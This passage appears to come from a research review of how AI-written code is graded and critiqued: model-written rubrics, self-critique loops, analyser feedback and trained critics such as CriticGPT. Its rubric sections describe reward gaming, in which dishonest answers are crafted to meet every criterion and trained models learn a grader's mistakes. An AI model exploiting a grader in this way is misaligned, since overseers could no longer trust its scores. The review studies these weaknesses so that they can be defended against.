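They also describe a serious drawback of short principles, which leave important questions of value to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that a model works out what "good for humanity" means from its training data, so it may favour the views most common there, and developers may not notice until people are using the model. A grader told only to prefer "secure" code would also have to work out what "secure" means from its training data.

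Much of the later work has been about choosing or adapting principles. *C3AI* (2025) narrowed 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15 for training, and *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI* (2025) set up a comparison of vague and specialised principles for mental-health chatbots. (A later section covers training with broad and specific security prompts.)

Different models also interpret the same standard differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged whether 5,000 chatbot answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37% and o3 36%, and the agreement between them had a kappa of 0.42. Most disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules rather than oversights. All three models are old now, and the answers weren't code, but the result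 suggests that failure rates from different graders shouldn't be compared.

### When models write the rubric

Developers increasingly use rubrics as training signals. A grader checks an answer against each criterion, and the model being trained gets a reward based on how many criteria the answer meets. Good rubrics take experts a long time to write, so developers often have a language model write them.

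Chen and colleagues warn that a poor rubric can be worse than none. Their main figures come from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), in which graders picked the better answer in each of 350 pairs from JudgeBench. This benchmark covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, but isn't about security.

| How the grader judged | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
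|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| Rubric written from the question alone | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Rubric written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| Rubric refined by the researchers' method | 73.3% | 64.8% |

The refinement splits criteria that too many answers satisfy and removes criteria that overlap or seem to favour worse answers. It helped both graders, while seeing sample answers helped only GPT-4o.

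An accuracy of 42.9% is worse than guessing, possibly because both answers often met every criterion and the grader got no credit for ties. In a later study that used newer models and gave half credit for ties, rubrics written from the question alone scored 62% on JudgeBench. So the 13-point drop occurred in the earlier setup but isn't a reliable estimate of the harm in others.

The survey by Chen and colleagues also found that replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved accuracy by 27% on average on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers. The model-written rubrics gave too much weight to format and length and too little to requirements implicit in the question. This result may matter more for code, where security is usually an implicit requirement, but it doesn't show that rubrics for code have the same problem.

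Training makes such gaps more damaging, because the model is rewarded for any answer that meets the criteria, good or bad. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the team that also ran the later JudgeBench test, illustrates two ways this can happen. A rubric can omit something. If it checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. A criterion can also be too loose. If it asks for a definition of convergence without saying what a correct one contains, a wrong definition passes. A rubric for the search page could fail in either way, by leaving out the debugging mode or by asking only that the page "handles user input safely".

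RubricArmor is a method for finding these gaps before training. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, a second confirms that the answer is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The process runs for up to seven rounds. Across nine sets of paired answers, average accuracy rose from 70.1% with unrevised rubrics to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method. On the two coding sets, the gains were about 3 points each. The rubrics hardly got longer, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

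Average accuracy was only 71.7% when the first model described possible weaknesses in the rubric without writing a bad answer to prove them. Yang and colleagues compare this to asking a model to critique its own rubric. In this case, showing a failure was much more useful than criticizing the rubric in general terms. They also used the revised rubrics to train three small models, which did better on 13 of 15 measures than when trained with other rubrics, but those tests covered general requests, not secure code.

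*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics on questions that the supplied documents can't answer. One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents gave no such number and reported no trials of whether the drug prevents infection. A model-written rubric treated the lack of trials as a probability of zero, so an answer of "0.0%" scored 100 out of 100. An honest answer, which said the number couldn't be calculated from those documents, scored 36.

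Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such questions. Another model then saw each rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as highly as possible. A dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one on 8% to 26% of the questions, depending on which model had written the rubric. On 45 especially difficult questions, no dishonest answer scored as high as the honest one when the rubrics were based on a prepared list of permitted and forbidden claims. Good rubrics were therefore possible, but their writer had to know in advance what a bad answer would claim.

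The rates also depend on the checker, another model that decides whether an answer is dishonest. Qin and colleagues kept one set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores the same and changed only the checker's setup. The measured failure rate was 33% with the original setup and 76% and 67% with two others.

### The trade-off between consistency and coverage

A precise rubric lets graders agree, but it can't penalise a flaw that nobody listed. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some true standard of quality that is uncorrelated with the list's scores. The proof shows only that such a standard exists, so it rules out a single list that works for every task but doesn't mean that a sensible security checklist would do badly on ordinary programs.

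A precise criterion can also be wrong for a particular task. For example, one static-analysis rule warns against letting a server accept connections from any network address, but the BaxBench specification requires this because the tests can't reach the program otherwise. When Lunghi and colleagues passed the rule's warning to models writing BaxBench programs, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though they were instructed to put the task first. A grader with a broader standard might have accepted the setting as necessary.

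A broad standard can also cover problems that the author of a checklist didn't think of, such as the debugging mode in the search page. But the grader then has to decide what counts as a security problem and how serious it has to be. If that grader is also used in training, the model will learn to match how the grader judges security, including its mistakes.

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) grades bug reports using a compromise in which the vulnerability is specified in advance, but a report can describe it in any words and suggest any reasonable repair. The grader, GPT-5.5, receives the report and a description of a vulnerability that the company had already confirmed. It judges whether a developer who acted on the report would have substantially reduced the problem, and it may answer "unknown".

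This works only for flaws that somebody has already confirmed, so the researchers measure recall but not precision. A report that matches no known vulnerability may be a false alarm or a new discovery. To find out which, a grader would have to answer the general question of whether the code is secure, and the two engineers in the study by Lunghi and colleagues agreed on that only two-thirds of the time.

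## Experiments in which a model criticises its own code without extra training

Asking a model to review and fix the code it has just written takes a few extra prompts and no training. The code that still works after a review is usually safer, but the review also breaks a lot of code, so the number of programs that are both working and secure often stays about the same or falls. Results are better when the model also gets outside information, such as an analyser's warning or the result of running the program.

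### What each round adds

Kim, Baldi and McAleer published recursive criticism and improvement (RCI) in 2023 as a way to get models to operate computers. Applied to secure code, it works like this:

1. The model writes a program for the user's request.
2. A second prompt asks the model to review the program for security problems.
3. A third prompt asks it to rewrite the program to fix the problems it listed.
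4. The researchers can repeat steps 2 and 3 on the new version.

Suppose the first draft pastes a visitor's email address into an SQL command. The model might notice this in its review and use a parameter in the revision. It writes the criticism itself, and all it has that it lacked on the first attempt is a finished draft to read and an instruction to think about security. If the review misses the flaw, another round gives the model a second chance but no new evidence.

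Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced the same year, does add evidence, because each round gives the model the outcome of another attempt. The model makes an attempt, gets feedback on the result, and writes a short note about what went wrong. It then tries again with its earlier notes in the prompt, which should make it less likely to repeat a fix that has already failed.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods like these and separates self-critique from critique that relies on a tool. An analyser or a test can provide information the model lacked, such as which line is dangerous or which attack succeeded. The model can still misidentify the cause of a correctly reported problem, and an analyser can raise a false alarm. Feedback can also come from a second model, which helps less if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

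RCI had a good reputation for security before the recent experiments. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier comparison of prompting techniques on GPT models in which RCI came first. But Patir and colleagues point out that researchers have usually checked such techniques with static analysers, so the reported gains may partly be an artefact of those tools.

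### Criticism from the model alone

Patir and colleagues tested RCI on programs that had to pass both functional and security tests. They ran the small open model Qwen2.5-14B and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on CWEval's 119 short tasks and BaxBench's 392 web applications. For comparison, they tried a security reminder. They also ran the OpenAI model in Codex, where it could open files, run commands and try out its code. Each method produced one program per task.

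| | CWEval: working | CWEval: conditional rate | CWEval: joint rate | BaxBench: working | BaxBench: conditional rate | BaxBench: joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 84.9% | 71.3% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 65.0% | 34.2% |
| with a security reminder | 82.4% | 87.8% | 72.3% | 53.8% | 71.1% | 38.3% |
| with RCI | 59.7% | 95.8% | 57.1% | 38.5% | 79.5% | 30.6% |
| in a working environment | 96.6% | 94.8% | 91.6% | 58.2% | 71.9% | 41.8% |
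| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.9% | 59.8% | 41.2% | 12.8% | 30.0% | 3.8% |
| with a security reminder | 68.1% | 63.0% | 42.9% | 12.2% | 41.7% | 5.1% |
| with RCI | 48.7% | 75.9% | 37.0% | 13.5% | 54.7% | 7.4% |

On CWEval, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini produced 72 programs that were both working and secure without RCI, but only 68 with it, because reviewing the code afterwards broke so many programs. When the model was instead reminded once to write secure code before it started, it produced 86.

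The exception is Qwen2.5-14B on BaxBench, where RCI raised the number of working, secure applications from 15 to 29. Few of the model's applications worked before RCI, so the reviews had little working code to break. The clearest improvement was in Go applications, where the share that worked rose from 7% to 19%, so the reviews may have fixed ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. The model's score is still low, and with one program per task, some of the change could be luck.

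Two examples show how a sensible security change can break a program. One CWEval task involved encrypting data with AES, a standard method, in a mode called CBC. The mistake to avoid was starting the encryption from a predictable value. During RCI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini switched to GCM, a mode that also detects tampering. Many security engineers would recommend that, but the program failed because the tests decrypted the result as CBC. In the other example, Qwen2.5-14B had to list the files in a folder using a system command that also prints details such as their sizes. Its revision avoided system commands, which prevented command injection, but no longer produced the required output.

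In both cases the model responded to a real danger but changed more than it needed to. The switch to GCM might have been an improvement if nobody had stored any data yet, but in an existing product it could make customers' files unreadable. Patir and colleagues don't report how many of the broken programs were reasonable designs in the wrong format and how many were faulty.

Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, got even worse results with three models that are now old. They showed each model the programs it had written that a risk score rated as probably insecure, and asked it to fix the vulnerabilities while keeping the program working, with up to three attempts per program. The joint rate fell from 6.9% to 3.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 5.8% to 2.4% for Qwen3-Coder-Next, and stayed at 15.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

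None of the three models fixed any flaw that required replacing an unsafe function, such as a file loader that can run code hidden in the file. They usually kept the function and added superficial checks around it. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini that it could replace the function even if this broke compatibility, it removed the vulnerability in 35% of cases. But only 4.6% of the repaired programs both worked and were secure.

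These tests were very strict. In a related experiment with examples of secure code in the prompts, GPT-4o-mini's repairs often failed because the output lacked a final line break. So the low joint rates partly reflect small differences in format. Still, the models changed too little when told to preserve the program's behaviour and too much under RCI. To revise code well, a model has to identify which behaviour other code depends on, and a general instruction to fix the security problems doesn't specify that behaviour.

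### Why a working environment helped so much

GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, running in Codex, achieved by far the best result in the CWEval experiment, with a joint rate of 91.6%. The model could run its program and detect when it didn't work, which is where RCI went wrong. It had no access to the benchmark's security tests and received no feedback on whether an attack had succeeded.

Patir and colleagues conclude that the environment helped the model build software rather than teaching it anything about security. On BaxBench, the share of working programs that were secure rose only from 65.0% to 71.9%, which fits that conclusion. On CWEval it rose from 71.3% to 94.8%, which fits less well, because running a program to see whether it works shouldn't by itself remove so many security flaws. Codex also comes with its own instructions and lets the model work in many steps, and the experiment can't show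 which of these made the difference.

The BaxBench score may even understate the benefit, because the model failed every Ruby task in Codex, although 32% of its Ruby applications had worked without it. That looks more like a technical problem than a lack of ability. However, the agents in LSCBench could also run their code, and about three-quarters or more of their working programs were insecure. An environment where the model can run its code seems most useful when the defence is familiar and the main risk is breaking something while adding it.

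### Knowing a rule without applying it

RCI looks promising partly because models have so much knowledge of security. Patir and colleagues tested four models on questions they wrote about published secure-coding rules. The models averaged between 94% and 97% for general rules, which mostly concern web applications, and between 86% and 91% for rules about C and C++. They were weakest at explaining why breaking a C or C++ rule causes a vulnerability.

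One question describes a web service that returns another user's profile without checking permissions, and asks whether the cause is a failure to clean the input or a missing permission check. Answering it is much easier than writing the service, because the question describes the mistake and includes the answer among the choices. A model writing the service has to add the permission check without being told it is needed, while also getting everything else right.

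Patir and colleagues subtract the joint rate from the score on the questions. The average gap is 48 points on CWEval and 73 on BaxBench. The exact sizes don't mean much, because a model can get many of the answers right by guessing but can't produce a working web application that way. Much of the BaxBench gap also comes from applications that don't work at all. Even so, the models often wrote code that broke rules they could recognise.

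When Patir and colleagues put the rule in the prompt, the conditional rate rose by 12.4 points on average across the two benchmarks, but the joint rate fell by 1.1 points. As with RCI, the models followed the security advice but broke other things, which suggests that forgetting the rule is not the whole problem.

A rule can also be too general to prevent the flaw. In one task, the program had to put a user's text into the header of a web response, where a line break would let the user add extra headers. A version of Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned for security wrote a program that checked only whether the text could be encoded, and line breaks pass that check. A reviewer looking for "input validation" might see the check and approve the program, so a critique has to identify the exact danger to be useful.

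### Feedback from an analyser

Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, used a static analyser to guide models in revising their own code. They gave five open models 1,404 tasks in eight languages, from a corrected version of CyberSecEval. The analyser scanned each program, and the next prompt contained the original task, all earlier attempts, and the types of weakness it found, with short hints. The model then had to make small, targeted changes and return only the code.

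On average, 70.74% of programs passed the analyser at the start and 79.43% after three rounds. The first round added 6.0 percentage points, the second 1.7 and the third 1.0. Qwen2.5-Coder improved most, from 72.9% to 84.5%. In its first round, nearly 8% of its programs went from insecure to secure and fewer than 1% from secure to insecure. New flaws became slightly more common in later rounds. Datta and colleagues therefore recommend one round for every program and further rounds only for those that still have warnings.

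The analyser does most of the criticising, although the researchers describe this as self-critique. The model never writes an assessment of its own code, and even the type of flaw comes from the analyser. The same analyser also decides the score, so a model can improve its result by removing whatever triggered the warning, even if the program stops working or keeps a flaw that the analyser can't recognise. The researchers counted incomplete code as insecure, but they ran no functional tests, so the joint pass rate could have risen, stayed the same or fallen.

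Yan and colleagues tested whether the wording of an analyser's warning matters. They ran CodeQL on Python programs written by eight models and asked each model to repair its own vulnerable code. Some repair prompts contained only CodeQL's short description and the line number. Others contained GPT-4o's explanation of why the code was dangerous and how to fix it.

On the larger of their two benchmarks, the share of GPT-4o's programs with any CodeQL warning fell from 18.0% to 6.8% with the short description and to 3.7% with the explanation. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 went from 9.8% to 5.4% and 2.4%. Since GPT-4o wrote the explanations for every model, it was in effect criticising its own code, but with CodeQL pointing to the problem. Weaker models gained little or nothing, perhaps because they were bad at following instructions. (All eight models are very old now, and CodeQL again provided both the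 feedback and the score.)

The same researchers also tested criticism before coding. Each model listed five weaknesses that the task might lead to, then tried to avoid them when writing the program. On the smaller benchmark, the share of GPT-4o's programs with the weakness the task was designed to test fell from 25.6% to 13.2%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 12.4% to 22.3%. Most of the increase came from 70 tasks where GPT-3.5 Turbo's list had left out the relevant weakness. On those tasks the rate rose from 4.3% to 22.9%, possibly because the listed weaknesses distracted the model from the relevant one.

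Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *SecReason* that warnings can help, because they ran functional and security tests on the resulting code. Recent models usually draft their code while reasoning, well before they give the final answer. SecReason scans the draft as the model writes it. When the draft matches a rule, the system interrupts the model, inserts a short warning, and lets it continue.

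Han and colleagues tried this with two models on tasks where the models had otherwise written vulnerable code. The share of attempts that produced working, secure code rose from below 15% to between 72.8% and 98.1%, depending on the model and benchmark. Because they chose tasks that the models had got wrong, the average improvement across all tasks would be much smaller. They had also calibrated the rules on a collection of code, so an ordinary analyser might do worse. Even so, the models could evidently write secure versions of most of these programs once the flaw was pointed out.

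### Repeated revision and feedback from tests

More rounds of revision can also make code less secure. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), Shukla, Joshi and Syed examined 400 code samples from 40 rounds of supposed improvements, using four styles of prompt. Critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% after five rounds. In the study by Datta and colleagues, the analyser could catch a new flaw after each round and report it to the model. Without such a check, a flaw that appears in one revision may carry over to the next.

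A test can provide such a check and also show whether the program still works. In *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, Cheng (2026) tested a repair loop on three AI-written web applications for running courses, in PHP, JavaScript and Python. ChatGPT-5 wrote a report identifying a vulnerability and proposing a repair, then changed the code. Cheng then ran functional tests and attacks on the application. If a functional test failed or an attack succeeded, the model tried again, up to four attempts in all.

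| Size of the repair | Working and secure on the first attempt | Working and secure within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole application | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| One group of features | 9 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

One of the two successes with whole applications is doubtful, because the attack tests on the final Python version produced errors and the attacks may not have run properly. In the PHP application, the repairs stopped the attacks by the second attempt, but the functional tests kept failing, the same problem RCI had.

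Cheng also tested repairs to 20 single files, and most succeeded on the first attempt. Cheng concludes that repair works better on smaller pieces of code, which is plausible, but the single-file prompts also named the vulnerability and included a working attack test. In the larger tasks the model had to find the flaw itself, so some of the improvement must come from the extra information. *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) had already described much the same experiment on the same applications, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

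### Why the studies reach different results

| Study | Source of the criticism | Method of scoring | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patir and colleagues, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on CWEval | The model | Functional and security tests | 60.5% to 57.1% |
| Patir and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B on BaxBench | The model | Functional and security tests | 3.8% to 7.4% |
| Siddiq and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | The model | Functional and security tests | 6.9% to 3.7% |
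| Datta and colleagues, average of five models | A static analyser | The same analyser | 70.7% to 79.4% |
| Yan and colleagues, GPT-4o on the larger benchmark | CodeQL, explained by GPT-4o | CodeQL | 82.0% to 96.3% |

The scoring method probably explains much of these results. Counting only warnings does not show whether a revision broke the program, and broken code may even appear safer.

The effect of self-critique also depends on the model. Yan and colleagues used the same prompts and scoring for all eight models, and explained warnings helped GPT-4o a lot but barely affected CodeLlama. A strong model also starts with more working programs, so heavy-handed revision can break more of them. That may be why RCI lowered GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's joint rate on BaxBench but raised Qwen2.5-14B's.

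The effect of the feedback's source is harder to judge from the table, because every study that used an analyser as the critic also used it for scoring. SecReason's results suggest that an accurate warning helps even when the program also has to work. There is no direct comparison in which the same model revises the same programs, once with its own critique and once with an analyser's, and both sets of revisions have to pass the same functional and security tests.

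### Does a critic share its author's blind spots?

A general argument for expecting little from self-critique is that the same model writes and reviews the code, so whatever caused a mistake may also cause the model to miss it in review. If the model doesn't know that a function is unsafe, it will use the function and then approve it. If it wrongly assumes that another part of the program checks the input, it will probably assume the same during the review.

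This argument usually rests on two earlier studies. Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues found that models gained little from repairing their own programs once the extra attempts were taken into account. The repairs worked much better when a stronger model wrote the feedback, which suggests that they were limited mainly by the quality of the critique. Neither study was about security, and both used models that are now very old.

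Tayal and colleagues draw on both in their survey. They add that self-critique can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and that a discussion between several models doesn't help much if they share the same biases.

A model may be able to find flaws in its own code because spotting a flaw can be easier than avoiding it. While writing, the model has to design the whole program and notice every possible danger, whereas a reviewer has a finished program and a direct question about it. The high scores on security questions support this, since many of the flaws involve rules that the models know. So does the experiment by Sun and colleagues described earlier, in which models identified the specific vulnerability in their own code about 70% of the time when asked whether it had any bugs. But that experiment included only vulnerable programs, and a reviewer that also finds imaginary problems in good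 code could do more harm than good.

Han and colleagues describe a mistake that doesn't fit neatly on either side. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by a visitor. Early in its reasoning, it noted two characters that the prefix must not contain because they would change which site the address leads to, but its draft didn't check for them. The model then reviewed the draft without using this earlier observation, judged the checks sufficient, and delivered the code unchanged.

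This was one case, and Han and colleagues have only indirect evidence of how common such lapses are. They searched the reasoning of six recent models for words related to security and vulnerabilities. Among answers whose reasoning contained such words, between 5% and 61% were still insecure, depending on the model and benchmark. A model can mention security without reviewing anything, so these figures don't measure how often self-review fails.

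The two sides may be describing different mistakes. When a model has learned a rule but fails to apply it, a specific question or a warning can often correct the mistake. Asking the model to look again won't help if it never learned the rule, and won't help much if the flaw depends on a policy that nobody stated, such as which files a visitor may read. None of these security experiments had a model and an equally capable model from another company review the same programs, which would test whether a model is worse at criticising code it wrote itself.

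### Confidence in its own code

A model that knew which of its programs were risky could revise only those and leave the rest alone. Siddiq and colleagues tested this by having each of their three models write 12,000 Python programs for 100 tasks. In a separate request, the model estimated the probability that its code was secure. They measured overconfidence as

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)$$

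where *N* is the number of programs, *p*ᵢ is the model's estimate for program *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if that program was both working and secure and 0 otherwise. If a model gives 60% on average and 14% of its programs succeed, the gap is 46 points.

| Model | Average estimate | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | about 60% | about 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | about 40% | about 17% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | about 47% | about 6% |

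This makes the models look wildly overconfident, but part of the gap comes from the question. The prompt told each model to assume that the code passed its functional tests, and the researchers then counted every program that failed those tests as insecure. When they looked only at working programs, the average mismatch between estimates and results fell by 31% to 39%, depending on the model. It was still 29 points for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Coder-Next, and 15 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. (Another analysis in the same paper gives smaller gaps for the same tasks, including only 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and doesn't explain the difference.)

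Asking for a critique first didn't reliably help. In one version, the models listed possible vulnerabilities before giving their estimates. Gemini 2.0 Flash's gap then widened from 24 points to 69 at the lowest randomness setting, while GPT-4o-mini's narrowed from 48 to 3 at the highest. A method whose results depend so much on a setting unrelated to the code is a poor guide to whether the code is safe.

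High estimates were not much more reliable. About 34% of all GPT-4o-mini's programs were broken or insecure despite the model rating them at 80% or higher. Only about 14% of its programs were both working and secure, so at least 70% of its highly rated programs must have been failures. A review loop that stopped once the model was 80% sure would therefore mostly have stopped on broken or insecure code.

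## Experiments that train models to criticise code

The prompting experiments suggest that self-critique often fails because the critiques are poor, so several groups have trained models to write better ones. This training requires a way to tell good critiques from bad ones, which is hard without a complete list of the faults. Some researchers ask people to judge the critiques, some plant bugs that a good critique should mention, and others check whether acting on the critique improves the answer.

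None of these experiments scores security separately. The ones on code measure whether programs work or whether the critic finds ordinary bugs.

### Critiques that help people find flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI worked mainly on summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They fine-tuned models on human examples of several tasks at once: summarising one aspect of a passage, deciding whether a summary had a flaw, describing the flaw, and rewriting the summary. In one example, a summary gives a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the setting is a video game.

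The researchers then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary, which either the model or a person had written. When people could draw on eight of the model's critiques, they found about 50% more flaws, though most of the extra ones were minor.

The researchers tested whether readers listed more criticisms only because they accepted whatever the model suggested. They had some writers hide a deliberate flaw in their summaries, and readers found it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the readers' other criticisms valid when the readers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest.

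The critiques were less useful to the model itself. They improved large models' rewrites, but only when researchers generated several critiques and used the best. Generating eight rewrites without critiques and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well.

### Recognising a flaw without reporting it

A model might be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. To test this, Saunders and colleagues generated two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower estimate. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, a person judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious the flaws were, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious flaw.

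If *Q*ₑ is the average quality of the answers kept using the estimates, and *Q*ᵪ the average quality of those kept using the critiques, then

$$\text{gap} = Q_e - Q_\chi$$

A positive gap suggests the model can recognise some flaws that it doesn't describe. The gap was positive for summaries and stayed about the same size in larger models. It was also positive for a type of logic puzzle, but negative for addition and for reading-comprehension questions.

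The gap is an imperfect measure of what a model leaves out of its critiques. An estimate can be accurate for reasons unrelated to a particular flaw, such as the model recognising the style of a writer whose summaries are usually poor. The critique method also has an advantage because a person discards invalid critiques.

### Inserted bugs as an answer key

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI applied the idea to code. The critic, CriticGPT, reviews Python programs written by another model, ChatGPT, although both models started from the same version of GPT-4.

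Most of the training data came from bugs that paid contractors had inserted:

1. A contractor takes a program by ChatGPT, adds a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. Models write several critiques of the altered program.
3. The contractor ranks three of these critiques together with their own description of the bug.
4. A scoring model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that score highly.

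In one case, a function was supposed to return a number of separate empty lists:

```
# ChatGPT's version
return [[] for _ in range(n)]

# after the contractor's change
return [[]] * n
```

The results look identical at first, but the second version contains the same list *n* times, so adding an item to one list adds it to all of them. The researchers asked contractors to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs much harder to spot.

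With the inserted bug, contractors can check whether a critique mentions that the lists are shared. Without it, they would have to judge which critique best followed a vague instruction to find the problems. They might not know whether an obscure claim was true, or notice that every critique had missed something serious. Contractors agreed more about whether a critique caught the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained an invented problem.

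The answer key covers only the inserted bug, so somebody still has to check anything else that a critique reports.

### What CriticGPT caught and what it invented

Contractors rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the known bug and whether it was comprehensive, meaning it left out no clear and severe problem. In separate questions, they judged whether it contained an invented bug or a nitpick (a trivial complaint), and they also gave it an overall rating.

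CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because they didn't know some of the libraries and because some bugs were very hard to spot.

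For a more natural test, the researchers used programs in which ChatGPT itself had made the mistake. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. They preferred them to ordinary ChatGPT's critiques equally often, so the special training made a difference. On inserted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

The 63% applies only to bugs that people can find, because a contractor had already noticed every bug in the natural set. Both sets also contained only programs with known bugs, so CriticGPT's rate of invented problems doesn't show how often it would raise a false alarm about a correct program.

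In another experiment, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it, remove comments or add their own. These joint critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unaided people. Contractors preferred the joint critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time. In overall preference, the teams did no better than CriticGPT alone.

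The critic catches more real bugs when it lists more problems, but it also invents more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining. They generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

where the score comes from the scoring model. A larger *λ* favours longer critiques. The average number of criticised passages ranged from two to five depending on the setting, and McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for training a chatbot. To find out, they would have had to train a separate chatbot with each one. The human-model teams had a better balance than CriticGPT reached at any setting, presumably because people removed some of the false claims.

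CriticGPT's results on the paper's few security examples are mixed. In one, a program was supposed to open files only inside a particular folder, but it checked only whether the file's path started with the folder's name. CriticGPT correctly called this insecure but exaggerated several smaller issues. In an example about encryption, it invented at least one problem.

McAleese and colleagues also revisited the gap that Saunders and colleagues had measured. They trained classifiers to decide whether a contractor had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Critics can evidently report some flaws that a classifier misses, so a classifier's verdict doesn't fully measure what a model can recognise.

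### How inserted bugs differ from real ones

The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the ones ChatGPT had made itself, and human reviewers found them harder to catch. This affected what the critic learned. Compared with ChatGPT, CriticGPT did better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned to leave out types of error that contractors rarely inserted. (This was before the researchers added the search for longer critiques, which helped with both kinds.)

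The programs were also short, and McAleese and colleagues didn't study bugs that are spread over many lines. Such bugs are still a problem for current models. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests code-review agents on human-verified bugs, reports that agents have more trouble detecting a bug when they have to connect distant parts of the code.

The critic became much worse when McAleese and colleagues trained it only on unaltered programs, with no inserted bugs. It did badly on both inserted and natural bugs, according to a GPT-4 grader. They suspect that contractors disagreed too much without a known bug to refer to, so the scoring model learned from inconsistent rankings.

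In one experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, and an early critic made no significant difference.

### Rewarding critiques that lead to better revisions

Another way to score a critique is to act on it and see whether the result improves, which doesn't require people to rank anything. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, did this with programming problems. Their method, CTRL, has the critic write several critiques of the same draft. A second model, which doesn't change during training, revises the draft once for each critique, and tests check every revision. The training signal for critique *i* is

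$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *R*ᵢ is 1 if its revision passes the tests and 0 otherwise, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of these results. Suppose the critic writes eight critiques and two lead to working programs. Those two get a signal of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so the critic becomes more likely to write critiques like the successful two. If all eight revisions pass or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from that draft.

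The critic and the model that wrote the drafts both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, so the untrained critic amounts to prompted self-critique. The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The last two columns give percentages of all problems.

| Critic | Working after revision | Went from wrong to right | Went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – |
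| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| CTRL | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained, five rounds | 9.2% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| CTRL, five rounds | 16.2% | 9.2% | 0.9% |

Untrained self-critique broke nearly as many programs as it fixed, which was also the main problem in the security experiments. Training the critic doubled the number of repairs and halved the number of broken programs. The trained critic also raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger model, from 20.6% to 25.5% after five rounds. On MBPP+, a set of easier tasks, CTRL raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score only from 77.8% to 78.8%, perhaps because most of the drafts already worked.

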